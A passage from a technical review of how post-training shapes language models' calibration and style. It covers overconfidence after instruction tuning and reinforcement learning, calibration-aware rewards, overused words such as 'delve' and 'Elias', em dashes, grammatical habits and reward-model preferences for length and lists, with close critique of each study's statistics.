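For short multiple-choice answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from that of the chat format. They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, first without and then with the markers that normally surround a user's message. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

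| Change | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +3.7 | +13.1 | +6.5 |
| Adding the chat format | +1.1 | +2.7 | +1.5 |

So most of the damage came from the change in the model itself, but the format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same study found tuned models significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

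*The Alignment Paradox* reports a much larger effect on trivia questions. In five pairs of models, the tuned version gave at least ten times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of 95% or more. However, one of the paper's tables shows Mistral 7B becoming less accurate after tuning, while another shows it becoming more accurate on the same two sets of questions. The direction of the effect agrees with other studies, but the exact multiples aren't reliable.

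One exception is *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

### Supervised examples and rewards

If the scoring-rule argument is right, SFT should preserve calibration better than DPO or reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Nakkiran's team found that Mistral 7B and a version of it trained with SFT were both better calibrated than a version trained with both SFT and DPO.

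*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the same training data for SFT, DPO and GRPO. SFT produced an ECE of only 0.034, while the other two methods made calibration worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT also repaired existing damage to its calibration. But the training data covered all seven test benchmarks, and SFT should do best there because it trains the model to match the data.

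*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) partly addresses that concern. GRPO gained more accuracy than SFT but remained overconfident, while SFT was better calibrated, even on data unlike its training examples. To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the base models and looked at the probability of the final answer token. They concluded that ordinary RLVR can't improve the calibration of this probability, because it can only reinforce responses that already give the token a probability near 1.

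Reinforcement learning can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that average confidence rose steadily as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was trained with GRPO. One measure of calibration error on a 2024 maths competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The starting value was already high, and the competition has only 30 problems, so this is modest evidence about the size of the effect.

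SFT can still harm calibration, because a proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities on the training data, which may differ from the questions users ask later. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT can significantly degrade calibration on multilingual tests. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example's token to other tokens, reduced calibration error in every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

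Training can also change how well confidence separates right from wrong, which ECE doesn't capture. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems in three ways. One used SFT, one used GRPO, and one used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token of the student's own attempts. Confidence here means how sharply the next-token distribution is peaked. The table averages four benchmarks:

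| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it later failed. After reasoning, it was the only model whose confidence clearly helped to select good answers. This is consistent with the findings of overconfidence, since a model can be too confident everywhere and still be more confident when it is right. But it is too broad to conclude that reinforcement learning ruins confidence.

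### Confidence in words

An ordinary RLVR reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model presents it as certain or as a guess. Answering "I don't know" earns zero points, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks have the same flaw.

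*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that, as predicted, models with stronger reinforcement learning attempted far more of the factual questions in a test. A model that attempts harder questions may look less calibrated even if its confidence on the questions it already attempted hasn't changed. The study therefore calculated ECE from stated confidence only on questions that both models had attempted.

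Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include the stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by stating its confidence honestly and also by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

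If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model could sometimes score higher by deliberately answering wrong. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 when it reports its confidence honestly, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest attempt averages 0.25. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty removes this incentive because it can never exceed 1.

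Damani's team found that ordinary RLVR substantially worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, while their reward made it better than the base model's. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

### Restoring calibration afterwards

Developers can also correct a finished model's confidence. A simple method, temperature scaling, picks the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. It leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

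Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions from a particular field. They attribute these models' overconfidence to preference training, which exaggerates people's preferences, an effect that carries over to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. A version of their method also penalises the difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy in each confidence group. Together, these methods reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. They also argue that beyond a certain accuracy, further fine-tuning makes perfect calibration impossible, so developers have to trade accuracy against calibration.

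Such repairs can affect several kinds of confidence at once. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested CalibSFT, a supervised method that targets stated confidence. When the researchers averaged the stated confidence of the samples that agreed with the majority answer, CalibSFT reduced expected calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar tasks and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped reinforcement learning, since its developer may have corrected the problem later.

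### What an outsider can measure

Someone who sees only a model's text can compare its stated confidence and its agreement across samples with its accuracy, provided they have questions with known answers. Measuring token probabilities normally requires access to the model or a service that reveals them. But if the model gives a one-token answer without reasoning, such as a letter, they can estimate that answer's probability by asking the same question many times.

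Such estimates are least precise where overconfidence is greatest. If a model gives the same answer 50 times in a row, its true probability of giving that answer could still be as low as 94%, since a model with that probability would give 50 identical answers about one time in twenty.

A sampling temperature below 1 also makes even a calibrated model appear overconfident. An outsider who can't set the temperature to 1 can't separate this effect from the effect of training. Stated confidence is less affected by temperature, but it depends heavily on the wording of the request for it.

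Rewording the question is another way to check a model's confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Paraphrasing did little to improve the base model's calibration because that model was already well calibrated on each wording. A chat model can therefore give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another, and repeating a single prompt would miss this sign of uncertainty.

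## Overused words, phrases and names

Post-trained models use some words far more often than people or base models do. The best-known examples are "delve" in scientific English and the name "Elara" in fiction. Readers notice such words quickly, but measuring the overuse and identifying which part of training causes it take more work.

### Measuring overuse

The usual measure divides a word's frequency in a model's text by its frequency in a baseline text:

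overuse = (model count / model words × 10⁶) / (baseline count / baseline words × 10⁶)

Both frequencies in the ratio are per million words. Some papers give the percentage increase instead, so a ratio of 84 becomes an increase of 8,300%.

The ratio of a word's frequency in model output to its frequency in human text is unstable when the human count is close to zero. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B and found "Elara" 85,513 times as often as in human text. Even if the name made up 1% of the model's words, the human rate would be only about one use in 8.5 million words. Doubling that rate would halve the ratio without any change in the model's output. The baseline for single words also came from a general word-frequency database rather than from fiction, where unusual names are probably more common.

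For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of the human ones, which would make the ratio of the two counts infinite. Juzek adds 0.5 to both counts, which makes the ratio 843, but adding 0.1 would make it 4,211. Juzek therefore also ignores words that appear in fewer than 20 of the model's endings, and looks at the difference between the two frequencies. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, so its ratio is lower than that of "additionally", at 314, but its difference is about 12 times as large.

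The method also counts a word at most once per ending, so a single text can't put an unusual word on the list just by repeating it.

### The search for the source of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They skipped words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and collected 50 others. GPT-3.5 also overused 21 of these when it wrote abstracts from summaries of 2020 papers. One of the 21, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in the biomedical abstracts.

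"Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?" examines six possible causes of GPT-3.5's overuse of 21 words in scientific abstracts: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, algorithms such as tokenization, a learned association between scientific writing and certain words, and RLHF. The words were much rarer in preprints, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the model probably didn't just copy their frequency from pretraining text.

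One popular theory was that models picked up "delve" from the English spoken by raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English, but the samples were too small to rule it out. Most varieties had only about a million words of text. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts, so a sample of that size might contain one use or none.

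They also measured the per-word entropy of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on human and GPT-3.5 abstracts. The base version's entropy was almost the same on both (1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for GPT-3.5's), while the chat version's was lower on the GPT-3.5 abstracts (0.89, compared with 1.05 for human ones). Fine-tuning or RLHF therefore seems to have made machine-written abstracts more predictable to the model, though the reason could be their grammar or structure as much as their vocabulary.

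Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Across 607 ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Some abstracts may also have read awkwardly, since the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to include particular words whether or not they suited the topic. The 2024 study therefore did not show that raters liked the words, though RLHF remained a plausible cause of their overuse.

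### Comparing Llama with its base version

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward looked for overused words by comparing a post-trained model directly with its base version. They took 9,853 abstracts from 2020, cut each in half and had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half. Both versions received the same prompt, and each produced more than two million words. These are some of the largest increases:

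| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 18 |

At 0.6 per million, the base model used "nuanced" about once in its 2.3 million words. If it had used the word twice, the ratio would have been 42. The usual 95% interval for rare events puts the expected count between 0.03 and 5.6, so the true ratio could be as low as 15 or as high as several thousand. Even 15 is a large increase, so the data are good evidence that the Instruct model overuses "nuanced", but they give a poor estimate of how much.

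Of the 19 words in the paper's main table, 14 have this minimum base frequency. The ranking therefore favours words the base model used exactly once. It may also leave out words the base model never used, because the formula would divide by zero.

The model probably doesn't overuse "radar" or "theanine", a compound found in tea, in general. Juzek and Ward explain that several of the abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct version repeated the word in its continuations. A statistical test that treats every word as an independent draw can make a few repetitive texts look like a general habit. But the list as a whole reflects more than noise, since it includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of language models.

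A model that uses some words more must use others less, and *Lost in Sampling* (2026) estimates how much of the vocabulary a model can still produce under given sampling settings. Across matched pairs, average word-level reachability fell slightly, from 0.740 in base models to 0.728 in instruction-tuned ones, though Gemma 3 12B was an exception. Overuse of a few words can therefore be extreme even when post-training barely changes how much of the vocabulary a model can produce.

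### Do raters prefer these words?

To test whether human preferences could explain the overuse, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They removed versions containing any of the 21 words from their first study, so that people wouldn't react to "delve". They scored each remaining version by how many overused words it contained and how much Llama's post-training had increased the use of those words. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length.

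One study recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. It excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and everyone saw pairs from the same set of 30. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives an average preference of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2. But that z-score compares the average with zero, when an indifferent rater would score 0.5. It implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above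 indifference, which isn't significant by the usual standard.

The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama, was also the opposite of what was predicted. People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out as machine-written, as "delve" did. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the explanation it was meant to provide for the word's increase.

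Even a small preference could matter, because training with a weak KL penalty can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. But the experiment can't distinguish a small preference from no preference with much confidence. It also compares whole abstracts that differ in many words, and possibly in sentence structure, so it can't show that raters prefer any particular word.

The argument that preference training caused the overuse also depends on the assumption that instruction tuning (SFT) didn't. Juzek and Ward cite only their own supplementary material for this, and there are good reasons to doubt the assumption. The SFT examples may come from another model that already overuses certain words. In the study of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction, SFT increased its frequency in all five model families, before any preference training. The Llama comparison is therefore good evidence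 that post-training causes overuse, but not that human preferences are the main reason.

### Similar preferences in other languages and models

Juzek found that models overuse words with similar meanings in many languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20. Matching translations by hand depends partly on judgement, but an automatic comparison of word meanings also showed more similarity between languages than expected by chance.

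Juzek found similar rankings of overused words for some models but not others. Two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on different English sentences had a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 between GPT and Google's Gemini. Removing the system prompt also had an effect, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.90. The study doesn't include base models, so it can't show how much of the shared vocabulary comes from post-training.

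Human writing is also becoming a less stable baseline. In 26 of the 34 languages, the 20 most overused words became more common in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while that of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. Changes in the mix of news sources could explain part of this difference, but the rise is a good reason to use human text from before ChatGPT's release.

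### Elias and the lighthouse

Overused words are easier to trace to their source in fiction, because researchers can search an open model's training data for specific characters and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. They gave each model five simple prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each.

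At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The researchers chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so some concentration was inevitable, but the words are rare elsewhere. The table gives their frequency per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in OLMo 3 pretraining data | Fiction in OLMo 3 post-training data |
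|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The overuse ratio for "Elara" is 11 relative to the post-training stories and about 1,000 relative to the pretraining fiction. Relative to the novels, the ratio is too unstable to be useful. Frequency per million can also be a misleading guide to how many stories contain a name. "Mara" has twice the frequency of "Elias" but appears in fewer stories, because the stories that contain it use it more often.

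The names are more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining fiction, but still rare. A classifier identified 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, and about 3,053 of them (3.9%) contained at least one of the 11 words. Nearly nine in ten of the generated stories did, with little difference between the four models. This suggests that training made one kind of story far more common than it was in the examples.

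The model may instead have copied training stories that answered a particular kind of prompt. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters that users requested. "Write a story" leaves the subject open, so the model's stories should be compared with training stories that answer equally open prompts. If most of those were about lighthouses, copying could explain much more of the result. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how many were. They did find that stories with the 11 words were concentrated in groups of generic fiction, which fits this explanation, but such stories didn't dominate any group.

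The stories made up 3.0% of all stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, which is a clue to what might have amplified them. But a higher share doesn't prove that a stage had a larger effect. For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answers, while the loss depends on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If "Elias" were equally common in both, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use the name more.

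The difference is especially important here because Ettinger and colleagues built OLMo 3's preference data on the idea that the contrast between two answers matters more than the quality of either. If the larger model that wrote the preferred answers used "Elias" more often than the smaller model that wrote the rejected ones, DPO could have accidentally reinforced the name. Counting the names in the rejected answers would test this.

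Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that post-training may teach models to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the training stories, leaving harmless stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. But to raise the share of stories with the 11 words from 3.9% to 88.3%, avoidance alone would have to eliminate more than 99% of the others. Post-training probably also adds some preference for these stories, unless open prompts already favoured them in the training data. The decisive experiment would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and see whether Elias disappears.

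### How concentrated are the names?

Elias isn't the most common character name in every model's stories. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given images or words in a fixed order, so the prompts were more restrictive than "Write a story."

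They measured concentration as the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, the sum runs over all names, and N is the total number of named characters. If three of ten characters are called Elias and the others all have different names, the result is 6/90, or 6.7%. This measure needs no human baseline, so it avoids dividing by a count near zero. With ordinary prompts the average was 7.3%, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally common names. The most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of a model's characters.

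In English stories, Gemma 3 27B favoured the character name Tiber, Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias and Qwen 3.6 35B favoured Elara. The 50 most common names in one language overlapped little with those in another. Real-life popularity didn't fully explain the names. Leo was the most common name in the French stories, given to 16.6% of characters, but it accounted for only 0.7% of births in the French register.

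The team then told each model not to use its 20 most common names. Other names became common instead, such as Hemlock, which Gemma used 44 times. In English, the share of characters with names found in an official register fell from 52% to 20%. In the team's figures, the probability of a match fell by about three-quarters, so the ban removed most of the concentration and moved the rest to new names. This contradicts the statement by Mozo Quesada and colleagues that the new names were just as concentrated as the old ones.

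A more effective method was to have the model write the story with placeholders for names and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability, from which software chose one set using those probabilities. This reduced the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.8%, even without penalising names that the model had used before. The models could evidently produce many other names, just as GPT-4o could describe a distribution but failed to sample from it. Simply asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

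Fine-tuning can also suppress the words and phrases a model overuses. Paech and colleagues developed a method that lowers the probability of the first token of an unwanted word or phrase and raises that of several alternatives. It removed about 90% of the listed patterns from Gemma's writing with almost no loss of quality. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested the resulting model and found that other names had become more common. The absence of a name such as Elara is therefore weak evidence that a model never overused it.

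The character-name study doesn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, so it can't show when the favourite names emerged. Hamilton and Mimno found documents from which the model could have learned the Elias pattern, but didn't test whether it would have learned the pattern without them. The character-name study overstates this result by describing it as having traced the pattern to its source documents.

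### Verbal tics

Users also complain about stock phrases, such as "That's a great question!" at the start of a reply. A verbal tic is a word or phrase that recurs across a model's replies whether or not the context calls for it. Frequency alone can't identify a tic, because some common phrases are useful, such as "on the other hand" before a contrasting point.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring separately how often a phrase recurs, whether it suits the context and whether a reply distorts what the user believes. For example, 30 of 100 replies might open with praise, and annotators might judge the praise unjustified in 24 of those 30. These counts cover the first two measures, but finding out whether the praise made anyone more confident in a false belief would require a test with users.

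Simple counts can treat ordinary connecting words as tics. An earlier version of the paper, which first appeared in April, ranked eight models on a "Verbal Tic Index", with scores from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its list of tics included "furthermore", "to be fair" and "on the other hand". The November version is a critical review of other research and public discussion, and concludes that comparable measurements of the newest models are scarce.

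Some users still complain about the newest models' stock phrases, while others find their prose clearer. Such reports are useful for finding phrases to test, but they can't establish how often those phrases occur, because people are more likely to post an irritating reply than an unremarkable one. They also often leave out the prompt or the exact model version. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exactly which service produced each reply and having annotators judge each language separately, since a phrase that is conventional in one language may sound excessive in another.

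## Punctuation, grammar and layout

Punctuation, grammar and layout depend less on topic than vocabulary does, so researchers can compare them across topics more easily. A model writing about radar has to use the word "radar", but no subject requires an em dash, a bulleted list or a participle at the end of a sentence. Researchers still need to hold the genre constant, because people punctuate novels and lab reports differently, and to report the prompt, because a single instruction can remove some of these features.

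### Em dashes

The em dash (—) is conspicuous partly because most keyboards have no key for it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that people often type one deliberately, while a model generates it like any other token. That study reports that em dashes became more common in medical preprints, and its companion, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), reports the same for US congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025. These increases suggest that people are publishing text that models helped to write. They provide little evidence about training, because nobody knows which model, if any, produced a given document.

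For *The Last Fingerprint*, E. M. Freeburg measured the models directly. Twelve post-trained models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. In one condition the prompt said nothing about format. In the other it asked for flowing prose without markdown, the plain-text notation that chat software turns into headings, bold type and lists. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the models:

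| Model | Company | No format instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people had an average dash rate of 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. Without a format instruction, GPT-4.1 used dashes about three times as often as the average essay, but less often than the essay with the highest rate. The two OpenAI models' rates also differ more than those of most pairs of models from different companies, so a rate should be attributed to a model version rather than a company.

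The instruction to avoid markdown removed all headings, lists and bold type from the output of eleven of the twelve models. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped using them and Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer, while GPT-4.1 used only 14% fewer. In two models outside the table, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose slightly, but the increases were small enough that they could be chance. A second experiment with four of the models added a third prompt, which also banned em dashes by name. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then used none. GPT-4.1 used 11.51 per 1,000 words with no format instruction, 8.20 when told to avoid markdown and 3.86 under the explicit ban. When the prompt asked for 5,000 words instead, it used 14.03 per 1,000 words with no format instruction and 6.97 under the ban.

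Both experiments used the same wording for the prompt without a format instruction, so comparing their scores on it gives a rough idea of the noise. GPT-5.4 scored 1.43 in the first and 0.75 in the second, and DeepSeek V3 scored 6.95 and 8.66, so differences of this size between two models wouldn't mean much.

Freeburg also compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics, with no reported format instruction. The base model produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the Instruct version produced none. If both versions used the mark equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time by chance, or more often if a single essay contained several. The Instruct model also produced none in about 10,000 words written without a format instruction in the main experiment, so a real decrease is likely, but its size is very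 uncertain.

Freeburg concludes that post-training lowered the rate at Meta and raised it at OpenAI. This is probably right, but Freeburg measured only the drop at Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base versions of these models, so the claim that their post-training raised the rate assumes that those base models resemble Llama's. The paper also compares Llama's 0.49 with GPT-4.1's 14.03, but the GPT-4.1 figure comes from the longer essays. The comparable figure is 10.62 or 11.51.

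Freeburg attributes models' heavy use of em dashes to pretraining data full of markdown, where various dashes separate one item from the next. A model that learns to mark boundaries this way has only one dash it can use in ordinary prose, the em dash. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Freeburg acknowledges that this account fits almost any result, since a high rate counts as amplification and a low one as suppression. It fits both Claude, which almost stopped using em dashes when told to avoid markdown, and GPT-4.1, which barely changed. Other explanations include the many nineteenth-century books in the training data, which used the em dash heavily, and raters who think it looks educated. None of the experiments shows which explanation is right.

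### Grammar and rhetoric

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) is the most detailed comparison of grammar. The team collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text and had them write the next 500, then removed texts that any model had failed to continue, which left 8,290. To compare the models' continuations with what the human authors wrote next, they used software to count 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as passives, types of pronoun and kinds of subordinate clause.

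The table shows how often three of the models used some of these features, as a multiple of the human rate:

| Feature | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("she left, closing the door") | 1.02 | 2.61 | 5.27 |
| Nominalisations ("development", "robustness") | 0.91 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| Paired words or phrases ("clear and concise") | 0.97 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
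| Adjectives before a noun | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Passives without an agent ("the model was fitted") | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o used about nine present participial clauses per 1,000 words, compared with about 1.7 for people. The Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size is an unlikely cause. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models to write in a dense, noun-heavy style and limits their ability to write in other styles.

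That holds for the features in the table, but they are among those that best distinguish the sources. Across all 66 features, the 70-billion-parameter base model was closer to the human rate on 40, the Instruct version on 23, and they tied on three. The Instruct version was closer on first-person pronouns, which it used 8% more often than people did, compared with 27% for the base model. Post-training therefore made some habits much stronger and brought others closer to the human rate.

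Base models also have a recognisable style, though a less obvious one. The team trained classifiers on one collection of texts and tested them on another. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately distinguished Llama Instruct from human text about 91% of the time, but the base models only 75%. A more flexible classifier, which can use combinations of features, reached about 94% for both.

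One weakness is that the tuned models were told to continue in the same style, while the base models received only the text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* shows that prompts can strongly affect style. When Jiří Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style became closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt. Temperature had no systematic effect.

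Of 16 models that continued British English texts, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the originals in style. Its continuations were about as close to the originals as two halves of the same human text are to each other. Some of the Instruct version's continuations had almost the same style regardless of the original. The comparison couldn't be repeated in Czech because Llama didn't produce usable Czech text.

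The frequency of other features depends heavily on the task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised people's essay drafts and increased the frequency of adjectives by 57–90% while cutting pronouns by 40–60%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by at least 31%. But when Llama 3 Instruct continued a text instead of revising one, it used adjectives before nouns about as often as people did. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negation in scientific text that a model had paraphrased, while all four tuned models in the study by Reinhart's team used "not" less often than people.

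*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones, so any difference in grammatical variety could come from the tuning or from other changes between model generations.

### How a taste for length and lists reaches the output

In preference training, a habit can spread because raters like it or because the reward model wrongly scores it as a sign of quality. Answer length was the first well-documented case. In 2024, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that preference labels correlated with length, and Ryan Park and colleagues studied the same problem in DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that a reward linked to length leads to wordier models. Also in 2024, Tianle Li and colleagues showed that style affects votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models.

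The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how little bias this takes. Suppose a reference model's answers average 300 tokens and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The reward rises by 0.1 for each extra 100 tokens, which corresponds to raters choosing the longer of two such answers 52.5% of the time. If length is otherwise unrelated to quality, the optimum multiplies the bell curve by an exponential, which moves its mean by

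(reward per token × variance) / b

With a penalty weight b of 0.1, the average answer grows by 0.001 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 100 tokens, or a third, even though the preference behind the increase would be hard to detect in a small survey.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such preferences with controlled rewrites. A language model rewrote an answer, for example to make it longer or turn it into a list, and then rewrote the result to undo the change. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of the first rewrite and the original, reduces the risk of mistaking a preference for rewritten text for a preference for the feature. The study tested 100 questions per feature on four reward models and three chat models acting as judges, and collected three human judgements per pair.

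The reward models scored the list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time. For lists, their scores went against the human majority on only about 13% of pairs, so the preference is not simply a reward model error. Their scores went against the majority more often for length.

The reward models' training data contained a similar preference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. If the format alone caused this, the reward gap would be 0.64. A reference model that used lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in 17% at b = 1 and 98% at b = 0.1. The answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, in which case these figures overstate the effect of the format.

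The same doubt applies to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour, and sometimes ask for, detailed answers, which tend to be longer. A model that writes more than its base version may have learned what its users want.

A preference for lists doesn't guarantee that a finished model uses more of them, either. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the Llama 3.1 8B base model produced 28 headings, list items and bold phrases across ten essays, while the Instruct version produced five. The Instruct version's rate was 0.54 per 1,000 words, compared with 1.91 in the main experiment without a format instruction. One of these two runs used a compressed copy of the model on a local computer, which may explain the difference. Essays are also a poor test of formatting in chat, where users more often ask for steps or options.

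Developers who try to remove one of these habits may create another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

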